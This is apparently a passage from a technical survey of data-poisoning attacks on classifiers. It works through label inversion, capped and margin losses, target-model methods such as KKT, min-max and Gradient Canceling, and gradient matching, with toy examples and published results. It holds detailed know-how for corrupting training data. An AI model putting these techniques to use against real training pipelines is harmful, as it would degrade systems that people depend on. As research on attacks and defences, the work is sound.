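The incremental and interval attacks generally did the most damage to the final model, while teach-and-reinforce did the most damage over the whole stream. On the three real data sets, the attacks were highly effective and did more harm than label flipping or the method of Biggio and colleagues, which ignores the order of the examples. Learners whose step size shrank quickly were the most vulnerable.

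None of these comparisons isolates the effect of label inversion, because all three new attacks use it and the older attack differs from them in its assumptions about the learner as well as in its loss. The argument for inversion in poisoning therefore depends mainly on the arithmetic of the loss.

### What inversion leaves unchanged

The hypergradient is $-M^\top H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$, and inverting the labels changes only the last factor, the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to the weights. This removes the plateau that the hinge loss has when every validation margin exceeds 1, because the inverted hinge loss, $\max(0, 1+m)$, has a nonzero slope at every margin $m$ above −1. The other factors can still vanish, as they do for reserve points and dead layers.

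The problem also remains non-convex in the poison points, because the learned weights depend on them nonlinearly. In the one-weight example, the learned weight is $w^*(x) = (20-x)/(20+x^2)$. The inverted labels are $y = -x$, so the attacker minimises $(1+w^*)^2$ instead of maximising $(1-w^*)^2$.

| Starting position | Ascent on true labels ends at | Descent on inverted labels ends at |
|---|---|---|
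| Below −1 | towards −∞, no sign errors | towards −∞, no sign errors |
| Between −1 and −0.49 | −0.49, almost no damage | towards −∞, no sign errors |
| Between −0.49 and 0 | −0.49, almost no damage | 40.5, every sign wrong |
| Above 0 | 40.5, every sign wrong | 40.5, every sign wrong |

Inversion removes the local maximum at −0.49, where the learned weight was 1.012. That weight raised the usual loss slightly by overshooting the correct value of 1, but it is also further from −1, so it raises the inverted loss, which the attacker is trying to minimize. The run to the left still occurs. The inverted loss levels off near 1 there, and the attacker has no local evidence that the minimum at 40.5 exists. Wang and Chaudhuri likewise report that their incremental attack suffers from local minima, even though it uses inverted labels.

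The inverted loss can also rank models wrongly. Suppose a filter misclassifies nine of ten emails, each with a margin of −1, but gets the tenth right with a margin of 19. Its inverted loss is 2.18. A filter that gets all ten right with a margin of 1 has an inverted loss of 1.31, so an attacker minimizing it would prefer the filter that makes no mistakes. The inverted loss gives too much weight to a few confident correct answers, just as the usual loss does to a few confident errors.

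### Choosing wrong labels for many classes

With ten classes, every image has nine wrong labels, and the attacker has to decide which of them to use. Muñoz-González and colleagues proposed what they call error-specific attacks a year before the work on online learners. The attacker gives the validation data the wrong labels that the model should learn, which produces a relabelled set $D'_{val}$, and solves

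$$\max_{D_p}\; -L(D'_{val}, \theta^*) .$$

With two classes and every label changed, this is label inversion, although they considered specific errors meaningful only with more than two classes.

The objective was tested on logistic regression with 1,000 training digits, with the aim of making the model read 8s as 3s. The validation set contained only 8s, all labelled 3, and the poison points began as copies of 3s and 8s with their labels swapped. With less than 4% poison, the error on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, mostly because the model called them 3s. The error on 3s rose slightly. The objective therefore works when the attacker can influence the model only through its training data, but this attack mainly affected one class.

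To lower accuracy in general, the attacker can relabel every class, for example by treating each 0 as a 1, each 1 as a 2, and so on, with 9 becoming 0. A classifier that always answers "3" then matches the wanted label only for images of 2s. If the $K$ classes are equally common, any constant classifier matches one label in $K$, and its average loss on the wanted labels is at least $\log K$, or 2.30 for ten classes. A lower loss means the model's predictions depend on the input.

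The result depends on giving each class a different wrong label. If the attacker wants every digit to become a 3, a classifier that always predicts 3 fully satisfies the objective, as in the attacks of Zhao and Lao. Assigning each class the label of its most similar neighbour may create a milder version of this problem, because several classes can share a neighbour. A classifier that always predicts the most common wrong label matches the attacker's target for every image assigned that label.

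Specific labels also make the task harder than necessary. If the attacker wants a 4 to be classified as a 5, classifying it as a 9 counts as a failure, even though that is also an error and probably an easier one to cause. A model can misclassify every image and still have a high loss on the attacker's labels if its predictions don't match them.

### The reversed cross-entropy

An attacker who doesn't care which mistakes the model makes can minimise

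$$-\log(1 - p_y),$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class. This is the reversed cross-entropy, after the ordinary cross-entropy $-\log p_y$, which extends the logistic loss to many classes. With two classes, $1 - p_y$ is the probability of the wrong class, so the formula is again label inversion.

*Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) uses this loss in an attack that slightly alters every training image. The attack reduced a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, from 93% to 37%. Random noise of the same size left it at 91%, and an earlier attack at 84%. The attack differs from both in more than its loss, so these figures don't measure the effect of the reversed loss alone.

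With many classes, the reversed cross-entropy can be low even when the model makes no errors. Suppose a ten-class model always gives the true class a probability of 0.11 and each of the others about 0.099. It classifies every image correctly, and its reversed cross-entropy is 0.117. A constant classifier with a logit of 4 for one class and 0 for the others is wrong on 90% of balanced data, but its reversed cross-entropy is higher, at 0.210. The attacker would prefer the model that makes no errors, because this objective rewards a low probability for the true class even if no other class has a higher one.

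### Limiting what one example can contribute

The attacker can also keep the usual loss and true labels but cap each example's loss at $\beta$, so that it contributes $\min(\ell, \beta)$. This idea comes from test-time attacks that look for a universal perturbation, one small pattern that fools a model when added to many different images. Like poisoning attacks, these attacks maximise an average loss over many inputs, which a few extreme losses can dominate.

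*Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) notes that, in the worst case, a pattern that fools the model on only one image could make the average loss infinite. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a "winner-takes-all tendency", in which the pattern causes very confident errors on some images while the model still classifies others correctly. Both cap the loss to prevent this, and *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023) still uses a cap for the same reason.

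In the logistic example, a cap of 1 gives the constant classifier an average loss of 0.51 and the inverted classifier 1.00. Any cap below about 2.6 ranks them correctly, but a cap of 5 changes nothing, because neither classifier has a loss that high on any point.

The cap creates flat regions. At the constant classifier with $b = 4$, the misclassified points have losses above a cap of 1, so their capped loss has zero slope. The correctly classified points have a slope of 0.018, as they do under the uncapped loss. The average capped loss therefore changes at a rate of 0.009 as the attacker lowers $w$, compared with 0.5 for the inverted loss. Both objectives rank the constant classifier below the inverted one, but an attacker who has reached the constant classifier would leave it about 55 times faster with inverted labels, given the same step size.

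### Margins, and a proof from test-time attacks

Another option is to compare scores directly. For an input of class $y$, let $f_j$ be the model's score for class $j$. The negative margin is

$$\max_{j \ne y}\,(f_j - f_y),$$

which is positive exactly when some wrong class has a higher score than the right one.

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) proves that when an attacker alters a single input to a fixed model, maximizing this objective finds an error whenever one exists. If the largest negative margin the attacker can reach is positive, the altered input is misclassified; otherwise, no permitted change causes an error. The proof assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, but gradient steps on a neural network may not find it.

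They also give a case in which an attacker using cross-entropy misses an available error. A linear model computes three scores from two features, $f = (-x_2,\, -x_1,\, x_1)$. The input $(0, -1)$ has scores $(1, 0, 0)$ and belongs to the first class. The attacker can move it a distance of up to 0.8.

| Objective | Best move | New scores | Cross-entropy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | (0, 0.8) | (0.20, 0, 0) | 0.97 | right |
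| Negative margin | (0.57, 0.57) | (0.43, −0.57, 0.57) | 0.92 | wrong |

Cross-entropy is highest when the true class has as little probability as possible. This happens when the two wrong classes share the rest equally, but then neither overtakes the true class. To cause an error, the attacker has to raise the probability of one wrong class and lower the other's, which leaves the true class with slightly more probability than before.

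This problem requires at least three classes. With two, the model makes an error exactly when the probability of the true class falls below one half, so the ordinary cross-entropy, the inverted cross-entropy and the margin all rank changes to a single input the same way. With three or more, inverting the cross-entropy doesn't remove the problem, because both versions depend only on the probability of the true class. Targeting a specific wrong label avoids it, and Robey and colleagues do this by targeting each wrong class separately and keeping the best result.

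Their experiments support the method for test-time attacks. They used 30 gradient steps and one start to attack nine image classifiers that other researchers had trained to withstand such attacks. The classifiers' accuracy under attack was within 0.17 percentage points of their accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks that used 100 steps and five restarts. Their method was about five times faster on average.

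The counterexample also applies to poisoning, because it concerns how the loss ranks different sets of scores. A poisoned model that produced these scores on a validation point would cause the same mismatch. The guarantee doesn't apply, because a poisoning attacker has to affect many validation points through one trained model. Running a separate attack for every combination of wrong classes would be impossible, since 1,000 validation images with ten classes have $9^{1000}$ combinations. The attacker can instead use whichever wrong class currently scores highest for each image, but this may lead to a local maximum.

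Like the hinge loss, the average negative margin can rank models in the wrong order, because one email misclassified with a margin of −19 outweighs five misclassified with a margin of −1. This problem doesn't arise with a single target. *MetaPoison* (2020) uses a margin loss to make a network misclassify one chosen image after training on poisoned data. With 5% poison, the loss ended on the side of zero where the attack succeeds in all the models shown, while without poison it stayed on the other side.

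When the objective averages over many validation points, the attacker can cap each negated margin $-m$ at 1. With two classes, maximising $\min(-m, 1)$ is the same as minimising $\max(0, 1+m)$, the hinge loss on inverted labels. A few emails that the filter classifies correctly with large margins can therefore dominate the average, as they can with label inversion. Capping those contributions too would bring the objective closer to the 0-1 error, but would also bring back the flat regions of that error.

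The only direct evidence that the choice of loss matters comes from attacks on inputs. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) compared losses for universal perturbations and found that cross-entropy fooled models on fewer images than losses that limit the class scores. In poisoning, Muñoz-González and colleagues mapped the loss and the error for one poison point in a three-class problem and found that the loss approximated the error well, so changing the objective would have gained little there. Such a change should help most when an attack can produce confident errors on one class, as in the logistic example.

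The table gives the value of each objective for that example's constant classifier ($w = 0$, $b = 4$) and inverted classifier ($w = -1$, $b = 0$).

| Objective | Attacker wants it | Constant | Inverted | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 error | high | 50% | 100% | no gradient almost everywhere |
| Loss on true labels | high | 2.02 | 1.31 | a few confident errors can dominate |
| Loss on inverted labels | low | 2.02 | 0.31 | a few confident correct answers can dominate |
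| Loss on specific wrong labels | low | 2.02 | 0.31 | with many classes, other errors earn no credit |
| Reversed cross-entropy | low | 2.02 | 0.31 | with many classes, can be low without errors |
| Loss capped at 1 | high | 0.51 | 1.00 | little or no slope on confident predictions |
| Negative margin | high | 0 | 1 | a few extreme margins can dominate |
| Negative margin capped at 1 | high | −1.5 | 1 | a few large correct margins can dominate |

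## Choosing a bad model first, then the data that produce it

With inverted labels, the attacker still has to work out at every step how moving a poison point will change the trained model. Another family of attacks avoids this by first picking a target model, a set of parameters $\theta_{tar}$ that performs badly, and then looking for poison points that cause training to produce those parameters.

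Fixing the target makes the second step much simpler. If the learner minimises a smooth convex loss, it will return $\theta_{tar}$ exactly when the slope of the training loss is zero there:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{tar}; x, y) \;+ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_{tar}; x, y) = 0 .$$

Any penalty on large weights adds its own gradient to the sum of the clean data's gradients, and this gradient is also known in advance. The attacker computes the total once, then needs poison points whose gradients sum to its negative. The attacker doesn't have to retrain the model after each change to the poison points or compute an inverse Hessian.

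In exchange, the attacker needs a target that is both harmful and attainable. The attacker can easily check harm by running the target model on validation data. Attainability is harder to check, since a few poison points may not be able to cancel the clean gradient at a model that fits the clean data badly.

### Cancelling the gradient by hand

In the one-weight example, the clean points contribute a slope of $200(w-1)$ and the five poison points at $(x, -1)$ contribute $10x(wx+1)$. Suppose the attacker chooses the target $w = -0.01$, which gives every clean point the wrong sign. The clean slope there is −202, so the poison points must satisfy

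$$10x - 0.1x^2 = 202 .$$

The solutions are $x \approx 28.1$ and $x \approx 71.9$. If the attacker puts the five points at either position, the learner returns −0.01.

With many features, the attacker can't solve the equation directly and instead uses gradient descent to shrink the squared length of the summed gradients. In this example, descent reaches 28.1 from any start below 50 and 71.9 from any start above it, stalling only at exactly 50. Gradient ascent on the validation loss failed from every negative start, either stopping at −0.49 or drifting towards −∞. Choosing the target model first avoids both problems here.

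However, the attacker can choose a target that is too high to reach. For each of four targets, the table shows the position that comes closest to cancelling the clean slope and what the learner then returns.

| Target $w$ | Best $x$ | Weight after training | Clean points with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 28.1 | −0.010 | all |
| −0.02 | 25 | −0.008 | all |
| −0.1 | 5 | 0.333 | none |
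| −1 | 0.5 | 0.963 | none |

Only the first target is attainable. For a negative target, the five points can contribute a slope of at most $2.5/|w|$, but balancing the clean points takes $200(1+|w|)$, so no target below −0.0123 is attainable. Aiming slightly beyond this limit still produces an inverted classifier, but aiming at the perfectly inverted $w = -1$ does almost no harm. A model with that weight already fits a poison point at $x = 1$, so the point has no effect on the weight there, and points further out push the weight back up.

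The limit comes from the fixed label. If the attacker could also choose the label, five points at $x = 1$ with the label −41 would produce $w = -1$ exactly.

### Replacing the clean loss with an upper bound

The min-max attack of Steinhardt and colleagues finds a bad model and the poison points together, so it needs no target model chosen in advance. The two-level problem is hard partly because the attacker and the learner optimise different losses, so Steinhardt and colleagues replace the attacker's loss with the learner's. They first replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data, which is reasonable if the model does not overfit. They then add the loss on the poison points, which can't be negative, so the sum is an upper bound on the clean loss. The attacker chooses poison points to maximise this sum, and the learner chooses parameters to minimise it.

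They then swap the order, so that the poison points respond to the model. This can only raise the value, and it makes the attacker's best reply simple, because for a fixed model all the poison points should go wherever the loss is highest. The result is a function of the parameters alone:

$$U(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_{tr}} \ell(\theta; x, y) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)} \ell(\theta; x, y),$$

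where the maximum runs over all permitted poison points. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, so is $U$, whatever the shape of the permitted region, and gradient descent on $U$ has no poor local minima.

The algorithm starts from an arbitrary model. In each step it finds the permitted point with the highest loss under the current model, adds that point to the poison set, and moves the model a small step down the slope of $U$. The lowest value of $U$ reached is an upper limit on the combined loss that any attack could cause. Training the learner on the finished poison set gives a lower limit on the largest combined loss an attack could cause.

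Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap between the two limits is at most the average regret of the descent method. Regret is the extra loss of a sequence of models compared with the best single model chosen in hindsight. For standard methods, the average regret shrinks as the number of poison points grows. The proof requires a convex loss, a permitted region that doesn't depend on the poison points, and a way to find the highest-loss point at each step.

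In the one-weight example with $x$ between −10 and 10, the bound is $U(w) = (1-w)^2 + 0.05\,(1 + 10|w|)^2$. Its minimum is at $w = 0.083$, where the highest-loss point is $x = 10$. The method therefore finds the best attack in that range from any starting point. The minimum of $U$ is 1.008, of which 0.840 is clean loss and 0.168 comes from the poison points.

With a wider range, the objective can lead the attack to a less damaging model. If $x$ may lie between −30 and 30, the minimum of $U$ moves to $w = 0$, and a mixture of points at both ends keeps the learner there. This model predicts zero for every input and has a clean loss of 1. Putting all five points at 30 would give a weight of −0.011, a clean loss of 1.022 and the wrong sign on every clean point. The min-max attack selects the constant model because that model's combined loss is 1.05, higher than the 1.045 of the model with inverted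 signs.

This preference is general because the combined loss has the same ceiling as before, the loss of a model with zero weights. For the hinge loss, this ceiling is $1 + \varepsilon$. An attacker strong enough to reach it makes that constant model one of the learner's best choices.

On real data, the limits on the poison points usually stop the attack well before this. With 3% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues raised a linear classifier's error from 12% to 23% on IMDB, a collection of film reviews marked positive or negative. On two image tasks, they certified that even with 30% poison the error would stay below about 7% for telling the digit 1 from 7 and about 10% for telling dogs from fish. These certificates assume that the defender knows the true class averages and that training and test loss are close.

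### Targets made from mislabelled data

Koh and colleagues introduced the KKT attack, named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions for a minimum, which include the zero-slope equation. To make a target model for a spam filter, they train a model on the clean emails and select the test emails on which its loss is above a threshold. They flip those emails' labels, add several copies of each to the clean training set, and train again. The new model should do badly on the test set because it has learned wrong labels for some of the test emails. It should still fit the clean training data fairly well, because the clean model already had trouble with the emails whose labels were flipped.

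A target made this way may not be attainable, so they made many. On the Enron emails, they varied the threshold and the number of copies to get 99 candidates. They discarded any candidate if another had both a higher test error and a lower training loss, which left 48.

For each target model, Koh and colleagues look for poison points that cancel the clean gradient. The hinge loss makes this easy for a support vector machine. A point with a margin below 1 contributes a gradient of $-yx$, which changes linearly as the point moves, so the squared length of the total gradient is a convex function of the poison points' positions. The attack also requires every poison point to have a margin of at most 1 under the target model, so none can become a reserve point with no effect. If the permitted region is convex and the attacker fixes how many poison points carry each label, a standard solver finds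 the global minimum. Koh and colleagues tried seven ways of dividing the points between the labels and kept the most damaging one.

They also added target models to the min-max attack. The original version can choose points that the learner fails to fit, which makes the combined loss high but leaves the clean loss low. In the new version, each poison point must have a low loss under the target model and a high loss under the current one, so fitting it moves the learner towards the target.

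The table compares the two attacks with gradient ascent on the validation loss. All three used 3% poison against a support vector machine. The defender always filtered the data before training, and each error shown is the lowest across five filters.

| Attack | Error on Enron (clean: 3%) | Error on IMDB (clean: 12%) | Time to reach 17% error on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
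| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max with targets | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The KKT attack's advantage in speed is more convincing than its advantage in error. It was about 600 times faster than gradient ascent, even though only gradient ascent ran on a graphics processor. Its lead in error was four percentage points, which is small enough that better tuning of gradient ascent might close it. Koh and colleagues used the test set to build and select the targets, so an attacker without access to it would probably do worse, but gradient ascent also had the benefit of the test set.

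The attacks often worked without reaching their targets. Koh and colleagues found that aiming for a very bad model that was out of reach could do more damage than reaching a moderately bad one. The one-weight example behaves similarly, within limits. An attacker who aims for $w = 0.05$ can reach it but causes no sign errors, while one who aims for $-0.02$ misses the target but still inverts the classifier.

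With more than two classes, the KKT attack on a support vector machine can require $k(k-1)$ distinct poison points for $k$ classes, or 90 for ten digits, and the attacker would have to search over combinations of how many copies of each to add. The min-max attack chooses the labels as it goes, and with 3% poison it raised the error on ten digits from 7.5% to at least 13.7%.

### Adding the point on which two models disagree most

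The KKT attack needs to know the number of poison points in advance. Suya and colleagues add them one at a time. In each round, the attacker trains the learner on everything so far, which gives a current model $\theta_t$. The attacker then adds the point that maximises

$$\ell(\theta_t; x, y) - \ell(\theta_{tar}; x, y),$$

the difference between its losses under the current and target models. The current model fits this point badly and the target fits it well, so adding it to the training set favours the target.

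In the one-weight example with $x$ between −10 and 10 and a target weight of −0.01, the method keeps adding points at $x = 10$. The first point lowers the weight from 1 to 0.45, the fifth brings it to 0.083 and the tenth to 0. The eleventh lowers it to −0.008, and the model then predicts the wrong sign for every clean point. No five points in that range with the label −1 could have caused a sign error, so the attack succeeds because it can use more points.

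The convergence theorem relies on the same freedom. It measures how far a model is from the target by the largest loss difference that any permitted point can show, written $D(\theta, \theta_{tar})$. After $T$ poison points, at least one of the models trained along the way satisfies

$$D(\theta_t, \theta_{tar}) \;\le\; \frac{\alpha(T) + \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, \theta_{tar}) - \mathcal{L}(D_{tr}, \theta_c)}{\gamma\, T} .$$

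Here $\theta_c$ is the model trained on clean data, $\mathcal{L}$ is the learner's total training loss including its penalty, $\alpha(T)$ is the regret, and $\gamma$ is a positive constant that depends on the target and the learner. The theorem's statement leaves out the penalty, but the proof includes it.

In the argument, the learner is a player who always chooses the model that fits all past points best. Such a player's total loss can't be much higher than that of any fixed model, including the target. If the player's model had a much higher loss than the target on every new point, the total difference would soon exceed this limit, so the difference has to become small in at least one round.

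The bound shrinks to zero only if the regret grows more slowly than $T$. Suya and colleagues show that the regret grows only like $\log T$ if the loss is convex with a bounded slope and the penalty is strongly convex, as the penalty on squared weights is. The target must be a model that the learner could produce from some training set with the same penalty, and the attacker must find the point with the largest loss difference in every round. Under these conditions, the attacker can bring the learner's model arbitrarily close to the target by running enough rounds.

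However, the theorem puts no useful limit on the poisoning fraction. It guarantees success when $T$ is large, but by then the poison points may outnumber the clean ones. An attacker who can add only 3% poison may still be far from the target after adding all of it.

The experiments used the digits 1 and 7 and the dog and fish images. Both attacks in the table have the same target and number of poison points.

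| Learner and data | Target's accuracy | $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy after KKT | Accuracy after Suya et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, digits | 83.3% | 0.48 | 82.7% | 85.9% |
| Logistic regression, digits | 84.5% | 0.30 | 97.1% | 87.1% |
| Support vector machine, dogs and fish | 67.2% | 0.09 | 71.8% | 71.7% |
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish | 67.3% | 0.10 | 99.5% | 72.5% |

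The KKT attack works about as well as the newer one on support vector machines but fails on logistic regression. On the dog and fish images, it left the model more accurate than the clean one, which scored 98.5%. With the logistic loss, a poison point's gradient is a nonlinear function of its margin, so the convex problem becomes highly non-convex. Suya and colleagues also face a non-convex search with this loss, since the difference between two logistic losses can have several peaks, but they search for only one point at a time and use random restarts. Their convergence argument still holds if each point achieves at least a fixed fraction of the largest possible difference.

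In another experiment, the team looked for targets with a lower loss on the clean data, which the theorem implies need fewer poison points. They changed the recipe of Koh and colleagues by updating the model used to pick the badly fitted points, instead of always using the clean one. For a support vector machine on the digits with a target error of about 15%, this reduced the target's total clean loss from 5,428 to 4,642. The number of poison points needed to come equally close to the target fell from 6,762 to 3,206.

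With a target chosen this way and no filter in place, the attack also beat the original min-max attack on the digits. At $\varepsilon = 0.05$ it reduced accuracy to 96.2%, compared with 97.0% for min-max, and at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ to 84.3%, compared with 92.9%. The min-max attack solves a convex problem, but it maximises a combined loss that includes the poison points, and here that loss was a poor proxy for how much the attack harmed performance on clean data.

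### Gradient Canceling and the two-level attack it replaced

Retraining after every poison point is impractical for large neural networks. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, return to the zero-slope equation with an attack called Gradient Canceling. It minimises

$$\tfrac12 \left\lVert g_{clean} + \varepsilon\, g_{poison} \right\rVert^2,$$

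where $g_{clean}$ and $g_{poison}$ are the average gradients of the loss at the target parameters. The poison points start as a random sample of clean training images and keep their labels. Gradient descent then moves all of them at once, and computing each step takes about as much work as an ordinary gradient. The attack applies to any differentiable model, and the learner is not trained until the poison points are finished.

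In 2022, Lu and colleagues raised two objections to target models. They argued that good targets for neural networks are hard to find, because flipped labels barely harm such networks, and that no one can guarantee that a target solves the original two-level problem. In 2023 they addressed the first objection with parameter corruption, which directly changes a trained network's weights to raise the loss, up to a limit on the size of the change. This gives a far worse model than any known poisoning attack could, and they then used Gradient Canceling to try to reproduce that model through poisoned data.

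The 2022 paper had kept the two-level objective. In its attack, total gradient descent ascent (TGDA), the attacker and the learner take turns. The attacker moves up the hypergradient at the learner's current weights, using conjugate gradients to compute the product with the inverse Hessian. The learner then takes some ordinary training steps without training to completion. The attacker trains a separate network to turn clean examples into poisoned ones, rather than moving each poison point individually, so it can produce tens of thousands at once.

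The next table shows the accuracy lost under both attacks, in percentage points. In every case the team trained a fresh model on the poisoned data.

| Learner and data | Clean accuracy | TGDA, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | Gradient Canceling, $\varepsilon = 0.03$ | TGDA, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Gradient Canceling, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, digits | 92.35% | 2.79 | 22.97 | 4.01 | 63.83 |
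| Fully connected network, digits | 98.04% | 1.50 | 6.10 | 1.72 | 9.77 |
| Convolutional network, digits | 99.13% | 1.11 | 9.55 | 1.31 | 20.10 |
| ResNet-18, small colour photographs | 94.95% | 5.54 | 13.73 | 6.28 | 16.40 |
| ResNet-34, photographs in 200 classes | 66.65% | 4.42 | 13.22 | 6.52 | 16.11 |

Gradient Canceling did more damage than TGDA in every row. The gap was widest for logistic regression, where TGDA found an attack that did less than 3 points of damage even though one that did 23 existed.

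Part of the advantage came from allowing the poison points in the table to have pixel values outside the range of real images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the values to that range, the loss of accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the fully connected network and 5.9 for the convolutional one. These losses are still two to five times those under TGDA.

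The comparison also doesn't show that the two-level objective is at fault. The attack that uses KFAC hypergradients keeps that objective but improves on TGDA's approximation of the inverse Hessian. It lowered the accuracy of a nearly identical fully connected network by 4.0 points with the same poisoning fraction, more than the clipped version of Gradient Canceling did. The ranking may also depend on the setup, since Gradient Canceling did poorly in a separate test in 2025.

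### Whether the local maxima are gone

For support vector machines, an attacker who has already chosen a target model can mostly avoid local maxima. The KKT problem is convex, and the method of Suya and colleagues can find the point with the largest loss difference exactly, because the difference of two hinge losses is piecewise linear. The min-max attack also avoids local optima if the loss is convex and the attacker can find the highest-loss point. These guarantees cover only the search for data that produce the target model, or a substitute for the attacker's objective. Finding the worst attainable model is still as hard as the original problem, and an attacker who starts with poor targets will end up with a poor attack even after solving every convex problem exactly.

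Outside this setting, the search for poison points can still stall. Gradient Canceling would be convex if the attacker could assign a weight to every possible poison point, because the average gradient is linear in those weights. In practice, the attacker moves a fixed number of points, which is not a convex problem.

One experiment suggests that this matters even for logistic regression. Lu and colleagues ran TGDA with as many poison points as clean ones, then used the resulting models as targets for Gradient Canceling. With the same number of poison points, Gradient Canceling lowered the accuracy of logistic regression by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 9.0 for TGDA. The target was attainable, at least if training had converged, because TGDA's own poison points had produced it. For the two neural networks, Gradient Canceling's accuracy drop was within half a percentage point of TGDA's.

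With neural networks, a zero slope no longer guarantees that the learner will stop at the target, or even go near it. The two-weight network $y = uvx$ is an extreme case. At $u = v = 0$ the slope in each weight is zero for any training data, because it is a multiple of the other weight. An attacker who targeted this constant model would need no poison to cancel the gradients. But the point is a saddle, and a learner that starts almost anywhere else will move away from it and fit the clean data.

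Suya and colleagues had trouble of this kind with their method on a small network trained on the digits 1 and 7, where they aimed to cause errors on the 1s. The loss difference fell sharply within a few rounds, but accuracy on the 1s barely changed, even with half as many poison points as clean ones. To get usable results, they had to train on the whole data set at once and start every model from the same initial weights. The method remained erratic on convolutional networks. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, got large effects after training networks from scratch, but they used the same random seed for all attacks, so their results don't show how much the damage varies between training runs.

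Attackers will often aim at targets they can't reach. By the thresholds Lu and colleagues derive, 3% poison was too little to reach any target in their comparison, so the damage came from partial cancellation. The exception is squared-error regression, where they prove that an attacker who can choose any features and any value to be predicted can reach every target with any positive poisoning fraction. The five points at $(1, -41)$, for example, were enough to reach $w = -1$.

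For classifiers, making the target less confident can help the attack. Halving all the weights of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged but lowers its loss on the points it gets wrong. This helps because a confidently wrong target exceeds the ceiling on the loss. When Lu and colleagues halved the weights of their logistic regression target, the damage at $\varepsilon = 0.03$ rose from 23 to 44 points. For the convolutional network, it rose only from 9.6 to 12.0.

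If the attacker chooses a constant classifier as the target, a successful attack will produce one. In the logistic example with 100 clean points per class, ten poison points at $x = -21$ labelled $+1$ cancel the clean gradient exactly at $w = 0$ and $b = 0.095$. The learner then calls every input positive and is wrong half the time. The attacker could have inverted the classifier with the same number of points, placed at about 46 and −46 with the opposite labels.

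An attacker who prefers targets with a low clean loss can end up choosing constant classifiers, particularly when the classes are unbalanced. On data with 39% spam, the best constant prediction has a loss of 0.669, while a filter that gets every email wrong has a loss of at least 0.693. The attacker therefore has to decide what kind of error to cause before comparing losses. Unlike an attacker who climbs the validation loss, one with a target model can check the kind of error before making any poison points, by looking at how the model's predictions are spread across the classes.

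## Matching gradients or attacking a fixed model

Gradient Canceling uses the weights of a bad model that the attacker wants the learner to reach. An attacker can instead train a good model on clean data, keep it fixed, and look for poison points that would push it in a harmful direction if training continued. Other attacks raise or lower a fixed model's loss without considering the learner's response, and one doesn't use a model at all. All of these attacks replace the two-level problem with a one-level problem that is much easier to optimise but whose best solution may be a poor attack.

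### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, designed gradient matching for targeted attacks, in which a network should assign one chosen photograph $x_t$ to a wrong class $y_{adv}$. If the attacker could add that photograph to the training set with the wrong label, the learner would simply fit it. The attacker instead makes slight changes $\delta_i$ to correctly labelled images of the class $y_{adv}$, so that together they produce a training gradient like that of the mislabelled photograph. The objective to minimise is

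$$1 - \frac{\langle g_{adv},\, g_p\rangle}{\lVert g_{adv}\rVert\,\lVert g_p\rVert}, \qquad g_{adv} = \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_t, y_{adv}), \qquad g_p = \sum_i \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta; x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, so the objective is 0 when they point the same way and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The objective ignores their lengths because gradients change greatly in size during training, so lengths matched at one stage would be wrong at another.

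The weights $\theta$ stay fixed throughout the search. Each step requires only the gradient on the poisoned images and one more differentiation with respect to their pixels, with no retraining and no inverse Hessian. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison, which differentiates through several training steps on 24 models, takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. Gradient matching takes about as much as one pass, plus the training of the fixed model, so they can start from eight random sets of changes and keep the set with the best alignment.

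For single targets, there is good evidence that alignment leads to the attacker's goal. When Geiping and colleagues altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 images by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels, newly trained networks misclassified the chosen photograph as intended in 90% of trials, compared with 42.5% for MetaPoison. They also prove that if the whole training gradient keeps a positive cosine with $g_{adv}$, sufficiently small training steps lower the attacker's loss too. Because the attack creates this alignment at only one set of weights, they measured the cosine during training and found that it stayed positive on the poisoned data but was consistently negative on clean data.

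Alignment transfers less well between network designs. In a benchmark that limited changes to 8 levels, images made with a ResNet-18 succeeded in 45% of trials on that design but only 8% on the older VGG11. Making the images with six models of three designs raised the success rate on VGG11 to 35%.

For an indiscriminate attack, it matters how far the poison moves the weights, and the cosine doesn't measure this. In the one-weight example, suppose the attacker wants the model to predict inverted labels and so tries to lower $w$ from its clean value of 1. With only one weight, the cosine is either 1 or −1. Poison points at $(x, -1)$ push $w$ down at the clean model whenever $x$ is above 0 or below −1, so the cosine is 1 at both $x = 0.1$ and $x = 10$. After training, however, $w$ is 0.995 with $x = 0.1$ and 0.083 with $x = 10$.

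The clean data also hinder an indiscriminate attack more than a targeted one. A large network can misclassify one photograph and still fit all its clean training images. If the attacker wants errors on most inputs, the gradients from the clean points oppose the attack as soon as the model starts to get worse. With the five poison points at $x = 10$, the clean points stop the learner at $w = 0.083$, where the attacker's inverted loss still has a slope of 2.17. The proof doesn't help here, because the training steps it permits shrink to zero as the training gradient vanishes.

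### Imitating a harmful update at every step

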